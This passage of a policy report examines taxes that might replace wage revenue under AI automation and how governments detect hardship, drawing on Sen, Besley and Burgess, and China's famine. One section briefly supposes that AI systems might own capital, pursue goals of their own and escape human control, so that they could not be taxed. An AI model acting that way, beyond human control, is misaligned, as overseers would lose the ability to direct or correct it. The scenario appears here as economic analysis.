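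| Employment | 10 percent lose their jobs, and all or none find new ones | Labor's share of income falls | Up to 6 percent fewer workers, but no lost output | AI displaces workers |
| Tax rates | Current law | Current law | Current law; 15 percent on the gains if all go to capital | Higher on labor than on capital |
| Policy response | None | None | No new laws, and spending lags behind GDP | With and without support for displaced workers |
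| Who gets the profits | A few AI companies, or customers through lower prices | Owners of capital, under US tax rules | Mostly the richest fifth of US households | Mostly companies based abroad |
| Result | Revenue from 1.0 points of GDP higher to 1.6 lower | Revenue up to 3.3 percent higher | Debt 39 to 49 points of GDP lower | Revenue flat to 15 percent lower |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. The Yale Budget Lab measures revenue in dollars, while RAND measures it as a share of GDP. If the doubled gain in the Yale projection means that revenue grows in step with the economy, the economy would be about 6.6 percent larger in 2030 than CBO expects. If revenue were only 3.3 percent higher, the government would collect more dollars, but revenue would be about half a point lower as a share of GDP.

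The gains-to-capital scenario of Dynan and colleagues works in the same way. The 15 percent tax on the additional income is below the average federal rate of 20.6 percent, so revenue rises in dollars but falls as a share of GDP, while the debt improves. The extra dollars are enough if the government only has to repay debt or pay pensions linked to prices. If it has to match rising wages for nurses and teachers, or if voters expect public services to keep up with private consumption, revenue as a share of GDP is the better guide.

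Different assumptions about output explain much of the remaining difference. Dynan and colleagues take growth as given and assume that no output is lost when people stop working, while RAND starts with the job losses. If the economy grew as fast as in the gains-to-capital scenario and 10 percent of workers permanently lost their jobs, as RAND assumes, revenue could be higher in dollars and still fall short of what the public expected it to pay for. Neither group has modeled that combination.

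### Which data would tell the scenarios apart

Employment is the most useful thing to watch because it determines whether RAND's scenarios show a gain or a loss. The most important figures are how many displaced workers find new jobs and what those jobs pay. The unemployment rate alone could leave out people who stop looking for work. Counts of layoffs that employers blame on AI are less reliable, since employers choose which reason to give. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 121,401 such announced cuts through October 2026, more than twice the total for all of 2025, but only 1,265 of them came in October.

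Prices would show whether AI is becoming a monopoly product or a cheap commodity. If competition is strong, fees for legal work, accounting and software should fall, and AI suppliers should earn little above their costs. Fees would change less under a monopoly, and the suppliers would keep the savings as profit.

Corporate tax receipts are an early test of whether the government can collect tax on those profits, and so far the results look poor. American companies' pre-tax earnings grew by 30 percent in a year, according to the *Economist* article, yet corporate tax receipts fell by 15.6 percent in fiscal 2026. Freedom Bunker attributes the drop partly to larger deductions for investment and partly to the end of payments from a one-time tax on profits held abroad. This is closer to the lightly taxed profits that Dynan and colleagues describe than to the rising business taxes in RAND's monopoly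 scenarios. But the deductions mostly postpone tax, so receipts may recover when investment slows. Individual income tax receipts rose by 7.1 percent in fiscal 2026, and payroll tax receipts rose by 3.6 percent.

Productivity statistics will take longer to help. US productivity grew by around 3 percent a year between 1995 and 2005 and by 1.5 percent between 2005 and 2022, so an extra half point of annual growth could pass for normal variation for years. Most of the debt reduction in the shared-growth scenario comes from spending growing more slowly than GDP, and the yearly budget bills will show sooner whether Congress lets that happen. For countries that import AI, the figure to watch is how much their companies pay foreign suppliers for it. If those payments grow while domestic payrolls shrink, the losses that Ieong and colleagues describe become more likely.

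## Taxes and public ownership that could replace wage taxes

If automation shrinks revenue from wage taxes, governments can tax something else or own part of the businesses that replace workers. The loss may be modest at first. A five-point fall in the labor share would cost the US government between 0.5 and 1 percent of national income a year, and the loss in RAND's worst scenario is 1.6 percent of GDP. Several taxes could raise that much, but they differ in how easily people can avoid them and how much investment they discourage. These differences matter more as the loss grows.

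Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, divide automation into two stages. In the first, machines do most of the work, but people still consume most of the output. In the second, AI systems also use most of the output, for instance to build more data centers. Korinek and Lockwood would mainly tax people's spending in the first stage and the AI systems' capital in the second.

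### Normal returns and rents

How much a tax discourages investment depends on which part of the profit it takes. The normal return is the lowest return investors would accept, given the risk. Anything they earn above that is economic rent.

Suppose investors want 5 percent a year from a warehouse robot because they could earn nearly as much elsewhere. If the robot would earn 5 percent and the government takes 40 percent of that, they would keep only 3 percent, so they invest elsewhere. Nobody buys the robot, the warehouse moves fewer goods, and the government collects no tax on it. For savers, the loss compounds over time. In 30 years, $1,000 grows to about $4,320 at 5 percent but only $2,430 at 3 percent, so the 40 percent tax on returns reduces what the saver can spend by 44 percent.

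Suppose a company has the only license for a radio frequency and earns 30 percent where 5 percent would be enough. If the government takes half of the extra 25 points, the company still earns 17.5 percent and has no reason to give up the license. Korinek and Lockwood find rents of this kind in land, satellite orbits, rare earth deposits and datasets that nobody can copy. Monopoly profits on AI models would also count.

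Rents are hard to tell apart from rewards for risk, though. Imagine ten AI startups that each cost investors $1 billion. Nine fail and the tenth is worth $12 billion. The ten investments together returned only 20 percent, even though the winner alone seems to earn an enormous rent. If the government takes half of the winner's $11 billion profit and gives nothing back for the failures, the investors lose $3.5 billion overall. To avoid discouraging risky investment, a tax on rents has to refund part of the losses, which Korinek and Lockwood consider difficult in practice.

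### Taxing what people spend

As the labor share falls, even very high taxes on wages raise too little. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a government could collect from them as a share of output:

*maximum wage tax revenue = labor share ÷ (1 + response × labor share)*

If people work 0.5 percent less when they keep 1 percent less of their pay, wage taxes could raise up to 46 percent of output when labor's share of output is 60 percent. With a labor share of 20 percent, they could raise only 18 percent, at a tax rate of 91 percent. American governments now collect 25.6 percent of GDP from all taxes.

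A consumption tax applies to spending, whatever the source of the money. With a 25 percent sales tax, $100 buys goods worth $80 before tax, the same as after a 20 percent tax on wages and existing wealth. If the owner first invests the $100 at 5 percent, it buys goods worth $84, which is 5 percent more. The tax therefore raises money from shareholders when they spend their profits, without lowering the return on investing. However, introducing it would burden people who have already saved. For example, pensioners who paid income tax on their wages would be taxed again when they spent their savings.

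Sellers send consumption taxes to the government, but households bear most of the cost. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a 37.5 percent tax on all consumption would replace all current US taxes. By the same arithmetic, a rate of 0.75 to 1.5 percent would cover the revenue lost from a five-point fall in the labor share. Actual rates would need to be higher because most countries exempt some purchases.

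People with low incomes spend a larger share of what they earn, so a consumption tax alone takes a larger share of their income. Governments can offset this by giving everyone an equal payment. With a 10 percent tax and a yearly payment of $3,000, a household that spends $30,000 pays no net tax, while one that spends $300,000 pays a net $27,000.

High consumption tax rates encourage avoidance. At 37.5 percent, a customer who pays a plumber $1,000 in cash could save $375, and some people would do the repair themselves. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that if such problems limit the consumption tax, governments should also tax the normal return on capital, even though this would slow growth. Their model has no foreign countries, so it omits the VAT a country loses when the owners of its AI live abroad.

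In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, a published comment on their paper, Weinzierl (2025) argues that shifting to consumption taxes would be easier than they suggest. Most rich countries already have a VAT, and the US income tax works much like a consumption tax for households that save in tax-deductible accounts. Korinek and Lockwood accept this point in their paper. Weinzierl worries more about people who lose their careers. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, everyone receives the same payment, a form of universal basic income, whereas Weinzierl would consider large subsidies for work, including tasks that are unpaid today. Korinek and Lockwood cite research finding that payments should depend on work only if work has benefits that people overlook, such as social contact or political stability.

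Consumption taxes have support from many groups that disagree about taxing AI. Muresianu wants a US VAT whether or not AI transforms the economy, and RAND's *Tax Policy Options to Promote Employment and Mitigate Federal Revenue Impacts* (2026) includes one among its six reform options.

### Profits and capital gains

When companies buy equipment with their own money, they can deduct the full cost immediately, which already makes the US corporate income tax a tax on rents (profits above the normal return on investment). When they borrow the money, they can also deduct the interest, so the tax system subsidizes the purchase. A tax on rents would keep the immediate write-offs and end the interest deductions.

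Supporters of taxing AI profits disagree about write-offs. Muresianu wants full deductions for both wages and capital so that the tax falls on unusually high profits. In *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) of the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a US think tank, suggest repealing immediate write-offs. They argue that a company that pays $500,000 for a machine shouldn't get its deductions sooner than one that pays a worker the same amount over ten years. Their change would raise money sooner, but it would also tax normal returns, including those on equipment that makes workers more productive. They also want to limit interest deductions, which would move the tax closer to a tax on rents.

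Much of the cost of the corporate income tax falls on shareholders. At the current rate of 21 percent, the tax raised $381 billion in fiscal 2026, or about $18 billion per percentage point. ITIF calculates that the federal government would lose $245 billion if labor's share of income fell by five percentage points. To cover that loss, the rate would have to rise to about 35 percent, even if companies didn't move any profit abroad.

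OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). A higher rate would raise little from companies without taxable profits. Ramzanali also cites an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. RAND suggests a progressive corporate tax on profits per capita, which would presumably charge a higher rate to a firm that earns $100 million with 50 employees than to one that earns it with 1,000. Companies might avoid such a tax by merging with businesses that employ many people.

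Capital gains taxes reach shareholders even when the company pays little tax, but only if the shareholders sell before they die. Senator Ron Wyden's Billionaires Income Tax Act would tax gains on traded shares every year. Owners of assets that are harder to value could wait until they sold, but would then pay extra for the delay. RAND's options include taxing long-term gains at the same rates as wages. These taxes fall on normal returns as well as rents, so they discourage some saving.

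### Robots, chips and data centers

Employers would pay a robot tax on the machines that replace their workers. Korinek and Lockwood oppose it as long as people are still the main consumers, because they think governments should tax the goods and services people consume rather than the tools that produce them. A tax on tools makes everything they produce more expensive and leaves less output to share.

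Three economic models support taxing robots in some circumstances, because an income tax can't distinguish between a welder and a receptionist who earn the same, while a tax on welding robots can protect the welder's pay specifically. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles find that governments should tax robots while workers who do routine jobs and can no longer change occupation are still employed, and that the best tax is zero once those workers have retired. Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2023) finds that a robot tax in the United States would have a small benefit, which almost disappears as robots get cheaper. Costinot and Werning's *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023) puts the best tax at between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value.

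These models support a robot tax as temporary protection for some workers, but such a tax could not replace wage taxes. If American companies bought 50,000 robots a year at $100,000 each, a 3.7 percent tax would raise $185 million a year, a tiny fraction of federal payroll tax revenue.

Korinek and Lockwood write that governments could also use the tax to encourage companies to develop technology that helps workers instead of replacing them. This only works while people's labor is still valuable.

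Enforcement would also be difficult. Wamhoff and colleagues give the example of a law firm that uses AI and hires fewer new lawyers without laying anyone off. A tax on layoffs would miss this. It would also miss a new company that never employed people, and might even give that company an advantage over an older competitor.

A compute tax is a charge on the chips or data centers that run AI. Their owners pay it and may pass it on to customers. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a version based on electricity use. In *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*, Jacobs reports that larger data centers would pay more. The tax would also encourage companies to save energy and might offset some of the costs that data centers impose on other electricity users. The revenue depends on the rate, which her proposal leaves open. Companies could avoid the tax by building abroad,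 and Wamhoff and colleagues point out that utilities don't measure the power that data centers generate on site. The tax also doesn't distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them, which is part of the objection in Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer*.

### Token taxes

AI models process text in small pieces called tokens, and AI companies bill many customers by the number of tokens they use. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on the use of AI, set as a percentage of the price of the tokens. At a 10 percent rate, the company that sells access to the model would pay the government 10 cents for every dollar it charges a customer for tokens. The revenue would go to the country where the customer is, so countries without their own AI companies would also receive some.

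A company could cheat by underreporting its tokens, so Irwin and colleagues would ask cloud providers to keep independent counts. If auditors couldn't verify a company's figures, the company would pay tax on the typical number of tokens for that kind of model, much as Norway has used standard prices to tax oil companies. As a last resort, auditors would examine the model's internal workings. Irwin and colleagues rate the token tax as easy to audit, but they acknowledge that researchers haven't solved the problems with outside counts and typical figures, so for now auditors would need access to the model's internal workings.

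Some companies run free, downloadable models on their own chips, so there is no sale to tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest finding these companies through an international register of advanced chips. They prefer a token tax to a tax on computing because halving the computing a model needs for the same work would halve the revenue from a compute tax. But they propose a percentage tax on tokens, and its revenue would also halve if the savings halved the price of tokens.

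A fixed charge per token avoids this problem, but it becomes a larger share of the price as tokens get cheaper. Token prices fell roughly 200-fold a year for two years running, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens is 10 percent of a $5 price but ten times a 5-cent price. The investor Mark Cuban proposed a charge of less than 50 cents per million tokens and expected it to raise up to $10 billion a year, according to Head Topics' *Collecting a Tax on AI Tokens to Manage Rapidly Growing AI Infrastructure*. Raising $10 billion would require more than 20 quadrillion taxed tokens a year.

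The main bill in Congress, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, would charge large AI companies the greater of 2 percent of the market value of the tokens they process and 3 percent of their revenue from AI services. Using two measures makes it harder to avoid the tax by redefining a token. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, these rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5 percent and rise when it goes higher. The money would pay for jobs in areas such as housing, child care and elder care.

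For a rough illustration, suppose the tax covers a round $200 billion of AI sales a year, unemployment stays below 5 percent, the 3 percent rate on revenue applies to every sale, and customers buy as much as before. The tax would then raise $6 billion a year, or about 0.1 percent of federal receipts. If AI eliminated 1 percent of all pay, the government would lose about $34 billion a year in taxes on labor. To cover that loss at 3 percent, AI sales would have to reach $1.1 trillion a year.

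The token tax rate is too low to replace the tax lost when software does the $50,000 job for $20,000. The tax would bring in $600 a year, compared with the $12,650 in federal taxes that the job used to provide. If the employer keeps its savings as profit, corporate tax recovers about $7,100. The token tax would have to be about 35 percent to make up the rest, allowing for the employer's right to deduct it. The software would then cost about $27,000, still half the cost of the worker, so the higher tax wouldn't save the job.

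### Who should pay a token tax?

Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that lawmakers began choosing between taxes before deciding what the taxes were for. The token tax is an example. Korinek and Lockwood support it only for AI services that households buy, and Irwin and colleagues also exempt business use. Exempting businesses protects investment, but an accounting firm that replaces its staff with AI would pay no token tax, and the tax would amount to a small VAT on chatbot subscriptions. The bill in Congress covers AI sold to businesses, so it would raise more money, but it would also tax a tool of production.

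ITIF and the Tax Foundation object mostly to taxes on businesses' use of AI. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* argues that such a tax would rise as a firm used AI to become more productive, and would hurt small firms most because large ones can absorb the cost more easily. Muresianu compares these taxes to charging railroads in the 19th century to slow them down. He cites research that links weak investment in new technology to Europe's slower growth since 2000. He also criticizes Korinek and Lockwood for supporting taxes on tokens and robots, but doesn't mention that they would exempt business use until AI systems absorb much of the economy's output.

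Irwin and colleagues reply that governments could exempt small companies, set a revenue threshold and wait until AI profits are very large. These measures would limit the damage but delay the revenue. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, responds to ITIF's claim that wage taxes are in no danger. In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), published by Rep. Greg Casar's office, she argues that the tax will raise little if AI doesn't replace many workers. This is only partly true, because the tax depends on AI sales, which could grow quickly even if employment stayed high.

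Critics also expect customers to switch to foreign AI providers. A tax based on the customer's location would cover foreign sellers too, but collecting it would require their cooperation. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, considers this the main obstacle. In its report, the Oxford professor Ben Ansell proposes an international token tax, because a British tax alone would disadvantage companies that use AI and depend on audits of American and Chinese firms. The National's *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (2026) reports that Ansell's fallback is a tax on "AI unearned rents". Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries could act together, but acknowledge that the United States threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services.

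### Public shares in AI companies

A government can also own part of the AI industry through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. The fund's income would rise if AI became very profitable, as wage tax revenue fell, but its returns would be only modest if AI progress stalled. Korinek and Lockwood therefore describe it as insurance.

If the government buys the shares at market price, investors lose nothing and have no reason to invest less. But a government that already has a deficit must borrow the money. Buying $1 trillion of shares with loans at 4 percent costs $40 billion a year in interest, and the public gains only if the shares earn more than that. Share prices already include the profits that investors expect from AI, so large gains would require AI profits to exceed those expectations.

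Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would tax companies in shares instead of cash. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI services, AI chips, AI data centers or advanced robotics. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, leaving the government and the existing owners with half of the company each. Companies with large businesses outside AI would first have to separate their AI operations.

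Wamhoff and colleagues cite estimates that the fund would start with about $7 trillion in shares. The bill allows yearly payments of 5 percent of the fund's value, about $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 per American. The source of this cash is unclear. The payments can't require the fund to sell shares, so most of the money would have to come from dividends. But the leading AI companies don't yet make a profit, and few technology companies pay out anything close to 5 percent of their market value each year.

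Taking shares by surprise can't discourage investments that companies have already made. In theory, this makes it better than a yearly tax on normal returns, but Korinek and Lockwood consider it impractical because investors would expect the government to do it again. The Sanders bill also taxes shares issued later. If a company sells shares to raise $100 million, it must give the government the same number for free, so investors get half the ownership they otherwise would for their money. A startup close to the $200 million threshold would find it harder to raise capital and might try to stay below it or move abroad.

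A commission appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate would vote the government's shares. It could favor goals such as worker welfare and public safety over profit. Supporters may want this, but it could reduce the dividends.

### When AI systems use most of the output

A consumption tax would raise little money if people were no longer the main consumers. Korinek and Lockwood imagine an economy in which a few owners already have everything they want to buy, and AI systems spend nearly all their income on more computers and power plants. Alternatively, the AI systems might pursue goals of their own. In both cases, little of the output would be sold as consumer goods that governments could tax.

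One model of this problem assumes that a single AI system owns all the capital. After the government takes its share of the output, the AI system spends part of the rest on its own goals and reinvests what remains. People live entirely on the tax. If the government takes more now, people can consume more, but the AI system has less capital and produces less for them later. The government's problem is the same as deciding how much timber to cut each year from a growing forest.

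The table shows an example with capital of 100. Before tax, the amount left after the AI system's own spending is 120 in the first year, a growth rate of 20 percent.

| Share of capital taken each year (percent) | Revenue in year 1 | Revenue in year 30 | Yearly growth of capital after tax (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.8 | 291 | 15.2 |
| 11 | 13.2 | 89 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 24.0 | 7 | −4.0 |

The best tax rate depends on people's discount rate, meaning how much less they value consumption next year than consumption now. In the simplest version of the model, the two rates are equal, so if people value next year's consumption 4 percent less, the government should take 4 percent. The tax applies to the capital as well as the year's growth, so if capital grows 20 percent, a 4 percent tax takes 4.8 of those 20 points, or nearly a quarter. Faster growth doesn't change the best rate, because it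 makes waiting more rewarding but also makes people richer later, and the two effects cancel. If people care more about keeping their consumption even over time, the best rate in this example rises to about 11 percent.

Existing corporate tax could provide the legal basis for taxing AI systems that own assets, since it already applies to entities that aren't people. But it largely exempts the normal return on capital, which a tax on AI systems would have to include. Robot and compute taxes would also make more sense in an economy where AI systems own assets, because data centers and robots would be among the main things they own.

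Weinzierl is less worried about taxing capital in the second stage if people still control the AI systems. The economy would be so rich that some lost investment would hardly matter, and most governments already tax capital. Weinzierl agrees that standard tax theory needs radical rethinking on this point, because it ignores how such taxes help make the economic system legitimate. Weinzierl also asks why AI systems that people don't control would let anyone tax them. Korinek and Lockwood's calculation doesn't address that question, because it assumes that governments can still collect the tax.

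### Proposals in 2026

The proposals in the table include bills in Congress and ideas from companies and researchers. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes most of the bills.

| Who proposed it | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Representatives Casar, Foushee and Jacobs | Tax AI tokens or revenue to pay for public jobs | Introduced in the House on August 6 and sent to committee |
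| Senator Sanders | Take half the shares of large AI companies | Text published on June 18, not law |
| Senator Wyden | Limit tax benefits for new data centers and add an excise tax, partly to help displaced workers | Proposal, not law |
| Senator Warren | Tax data centers' energy use | Proposal, not law |
| OpenAI (April) | Create a public wealth fund and consider higher taxes on capital gains, corporate income and AI-driven returns | Company policy paper |
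| RAND (August) | Lower employers' payroll tax; tax profits per capita, wealth and capital gains; reform inheritance taxes; add a VAT | Research paper |
| IPPR (August) | Create an international token tax, tax capital gains like income and tax property at 0.65 percent of its value | Think tank report |

Some AI companies support parts of this agenda. Anthropic has proposed a sovereign wealth fund, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has discussed a tax on AI use. Bill Gates has called for taxes on tokens and robots. They don't support every design. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't answer Osmonbekov's questions about the congressional plans.

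Bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced. Ramzanali cites an October poll in which 64 percent of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes* quotes an analyst at the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, who expects more pressure on Congress if AI makes entry-level jobs hard to find across the country or if AI companies start earning large profits.

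## How governments learn that people are in trouble

A government with the money to help people still has to find out who needs help. When someone loses income, food or a home, the loss leaves a trace, such as a benefit claim or an unpaid bill. The trace has to reach an office that could help, somebody there has to believe it, and that person or a superior needs a reason to act. If any step fails, no help arrives. A government that wants to help may therefore not know about a crisis, and even excellent data won't lead to help if officials have no reason to act on it.

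### How each step can fail

If a parcel company in Ohio stops giving work to a driver who is an employee, the driver can claim unemployment benefits, and the company's next tax filing will list one fewer person. An independent contractor normally can't claim benefits, and no employer reports the lost pay. The contractor's own tax return won't show the loss until the following spring, and until then the only sign of it may be at a food bank.

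Some signs that people are in trouble never reach the right office. When the pandemic closed businesses in the spring of 2020, so many Americans applied for unemployment benefits that state websites crashed. Some people spent weeks trying to get through, and officials had no record of them in the meantime.

Officials can also read the same figure in opposite ways. The number of Americans receiving food stamps through the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) fell by an estimated 5.7 million, or nearly 14 percent, between July 2025 and August 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Brooke Rollins Says 'No One Is Starving to Death'* (2026). The Week's *Cutting the food safety net* reports that Rollins, the agriculture secretary, credits a better economy and the removal of fraudulent claimants. But a 2025 law also tightened the eligibility rules, and enrollment figures don't show whether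 people left because they no longer needed help or because they could no longer get it.

Analysts at the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), a forecasting service that the US government funds, began warning of a food crisis in Somalia in 2010, but donors sent most of their aid only after the United Nations declared a famine in July 2011. Many donors feared that aid would end up with the armed group al-Shabaab. About 260,000 people died in the famine. When drought returned in 2017, donors acted earlier. A researcher whom Renteria and Bhalla interviewed credits the network's warnings with helping to avert a second famine.

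For people in trouble to get help, their trouble must leave a trace, someone must report it, and officials must believe the report and act on it. If each of these four steps succeeded for 80 percent of the people who reached it, only 41 percent would get help. Perfecting one step would raise that to just 51 percent.

### Claims, payrolls and tax receipts

Administrative records, the data that governments collect while running taxes and benefits, differ widely in speed.

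| Signal | What it covers | When it comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Tax withheld from pay (US) | Total deposits, without names | The next business day |
| New unemployment claims (US) | People who lose insured jobs and apply | Five days after the week ends |
| Payroll data (UK) | Everyone on an employer's payroll | Two to three weeks after the month ends, as an early estimate |
| Food-stamp enrollment (US) | People receiving the benefit | About three months later |
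| Quarterly employment census (US) | More than 95 percent of jobs, by county and industry | About five months after the quarter ends |

Unemployment claims were the first official figure to reflect the pandemic in the United States. About 3 million people filed new claims in the week ending March 21, 2020, more than ten times as many as the week before, and the Labor Department published the number five days later. The monthly jobs report was much slower. Manning and Mance explain in *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics* that it combines surveys of households and employers, both of which ask about the period around the 12th of the month. In March 2020 that was just before most of the closures, so the report in early April put unemployment at only 4.4 percent. The April figure, 14.7 percent, came out on May 8, six weeks after the first surge in claims was reported.

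Weekly unemployment claims count only people who had an insured job, lost it and applied for benefits. A graduate who can't find a first job doesn't qualify, so if employers stop hiring without laying anyone off, the number of claims hardly changes.

Tax deposits arrive even faster but are less informative. If 100,000 people lost jobs paying $50,000 a year, the Treasury would receive about $5 million less on an average working day, out of more than $10 billion. The tax on one large company's bonuses could hide a drop of that size.

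The quarterly census is slower than the monthly employer survey but much more complete. Every employer that pays state unemployment tax reports its number of workers and their total wages to the state. The states send these reports to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which adds them up and uses the totals once a year to correct its monthly survey. In September 2025, BLS's preliminary estimate was that the survey had overstated the number of jobs in March 2025 by 911,000. The tax filings revealed a slowdown that the monthly survey had missed for several months.

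### Paying wages through the tax system

Payroll records can also help governments get money to people. British employers have to report each employee's pay to the tax authority, HMRC, on or before payday. In March 2020 the government used these reports to build a furlough scheme, which paid 80 percent of the wages of employees who had no work to do, up to £2,500 a month. Employers applied, HMRC checked each employee against the reports it already held, and the money arrived within six working days. The scheme opened a month after ministers announced it. Over a year and a half it supported 11.7 million jobs and cost about £70 billion.

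Most of the people left out of Britain's furlough scheme in 2020 had income that employers' payroll reports didn't cover. Anyone who started a job after the cut-off date wasn't yet on the new employer's records. Owners of small companies often pay themselves partly in dividends, which HMRC couldn't tell apart from dividends on ordinary shares. Self-employed people had a separate scheme based on old tax returns, so at first it excluded anyone who had started working for themselves since April 2019. The National Audit Office reported that as many as 2.9 million people were ineligible for the two schemes. Some of these exclusions were deliberate, such as the one for self-employed people with high profits, but others came from a lack of data to check claims against. Ministers let in many newly self-employed people a year later, once their tax returns had arrived.

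The United States has no equivalent monthly list of people's earnings. Lawmakers wanted to replace lost wages in full, but many state computer systems couldn't calculate that for each person, so Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's unemployment benefit. Many low-paid workers received more than they had earned. The federal government also sent payments automatically to people who had filed tax returns or received Social Security. Many of the poorest Americans did neither, so they had to register first.

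### Press, elections and strikes

An administrative record shows an official that something is wrong, but it doesn't give the official a reason to fix it. Political signals can do both. When a newspaper reports that a town has run out of food, ministers learn about the shortage and know that voters have too.

A strike shows how strongly workers feel because they lose pay, and it puts pressure on employers and governments by stopping work they need. People who have already lost their jobs can't strike. They can protest, but that takes organization, which hungry or scattered people often lack. Elections give every voter a say, but they happen only every few years and each vote has to cover every issue, so they work mainly because politicians anticipate them.

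Local officials, such as mayors and village heads, often see hardship first. Whether they report it depends on what happens to people who bring bad news. Similarly, national governments are often reluctant to tell the outside world that a food crisis is a famine because they fear losing investment, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026).

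### Sen on famine and democracy

The economist Amartya Sen made the best-known argument that these political signals save lives. As a child he saw the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), he calculated that Bengal had more food in 1943 than in 1941, when there was no famine. Rice prices had soared during the war and farm laborers' wages had not kept up, so laborers starved because they could no longer afford food.

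In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen argued that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. A free press tells the government what is happening, and voters punish a government that ignores it. Governments can also afford to respond. A famine rarely threatens more than a tenth of the population, and the poorest tenth usually earn only about 3 percent of national income, so a government can replace their lost income, for instance by hiring them for public works. During a severe drought in Maharashtra, India, in 1973, public works employed about five million people. India has had no famine on the scale of Bengal's since independence in 1947.

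Critics have disputed both the rule that functioning democracies don't have famines and the explanation that elections and a free press prevent them. The political scientist Olivier Rubin points to food crises under elected governments in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Niger's president said during the 2005 crisis that his people looked well fed. Defenders can reply that these crises killed far fewer people than the great famines, or that the democracies weren't functioning well. The second reply is weak, because no case could count against the rule if a famine is proof that a democracy isn't functioning. Alex de Waal, who studies famine in Africa, argues that elections and newspapers protect people only where preventing famine has become a political cause and leaders expect failure to hurt them politically.

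Sen accepts another limit, which is that journalists cover sudden starvation but rarely report the death of a child after years of poor meals. With the economist Jean Drèze, he estimated that India's everyday death rate was so much higher than China's that it led to more extra deaths every eight years or so than China's great famine did. Newspapers and voters may miss gradual losses of work and pay just as easily.

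### Newspapers and relief in Indian states

Sen compared whole countries, which differ in many ways. *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (Besley and Burgess, 2002) compares 16 Indian states from 1958 to 1992, all of which share a constitution and a national government. In its model, a selfish politician tries to help vulnerable people only if enough voters will hear about it. If the model is right, states with more newspaper readers should send more help when a harvest fails.

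The researchers studied how state governments in India responded to falls in food production and to flood damage to crops. They measured how much subsidized grain the governments distributed and how much they spent on disaster relief, controlling for lasting differences between states and for events that affected all of India in a given year. In a state with median newspaper circulation, a 10 percent fall in food production was associated with a 1 percent increase in grain distribution. In a state at the 75th percentile of circulation, the increase was about 2.3 percent. Newspapers in regional languages accounted for the effect, which makes sense because they cover local events for local voters. Richer states did not respond more than poorer ones.

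Besley and Burgess also found that governments responded more where elections were more competitive. Their evidence supports Sen's mechanism better than a list of famines can, but newspaper circulation isn't random. People may read more newspapers in states where they already take more interest in politics, and that interest could itself push governments to act. The study also measures what governments gave out, which doesn't show that fewer people went hungry.

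### China's grain quotas

The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people in the countryside, even though the rural population as a whole had enough food to avoid a severe famine, according to Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*. In a 2010 version of the paper, Meng and colleagues estimated that China produced almost three times as much food in 1959 as its people needed to survive.

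They then compared death rates across regions. Places that grow more food per person normally have lower death rates, but in the famine years they had higher ones.

They attribute this to how the state collected grain. Officials set each region's quota in advance from the harvest they expected, took a larger share from more productive regions, and couldn't adjust the quota when the real harvest came in. Suppose two counties of equal size each need 40 units of grain to survive. Planners expect the fertile one to grow 100 and the poor one 60, so they set quotas of 55 and 15, which would leave each with 45. Then both harvests come in 15 percent short, at 85 and 51. After the quota, the fertile county has 30 units and the poor one 36. Both starve, the fertile one more severely, although together they grew 136 units and needed only 80.

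Meng and colleagues estimate that this policy accounts for roughly a third to two-fifths of the famine deaths. Other causes, including the collapse in output after the state forced farmers into communes, explain the rest.

Better reporting could have corrected the quotas, but the political system discouraged it. Local officials had competed to announce record harvests. When the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the policy in the summer of 1959, Mao Zedong removed him and began a campaign against others who doubted it. Sen writes that the leadership believed it had 100 million tons more grain than it did. China's administration reached into every village, and many local officials knew about the hunger, but the information didn't reach the leadership because officials had good reason to fear reporting it.

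### Fewer people answer surveys

Payroll and benefit records miss people who have never had a job or applied for help, so governments also use surveys. The official count treats people without a job as unemployed if they are looking for one, and Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?* notes that only a survey can establish whether someone is looking.

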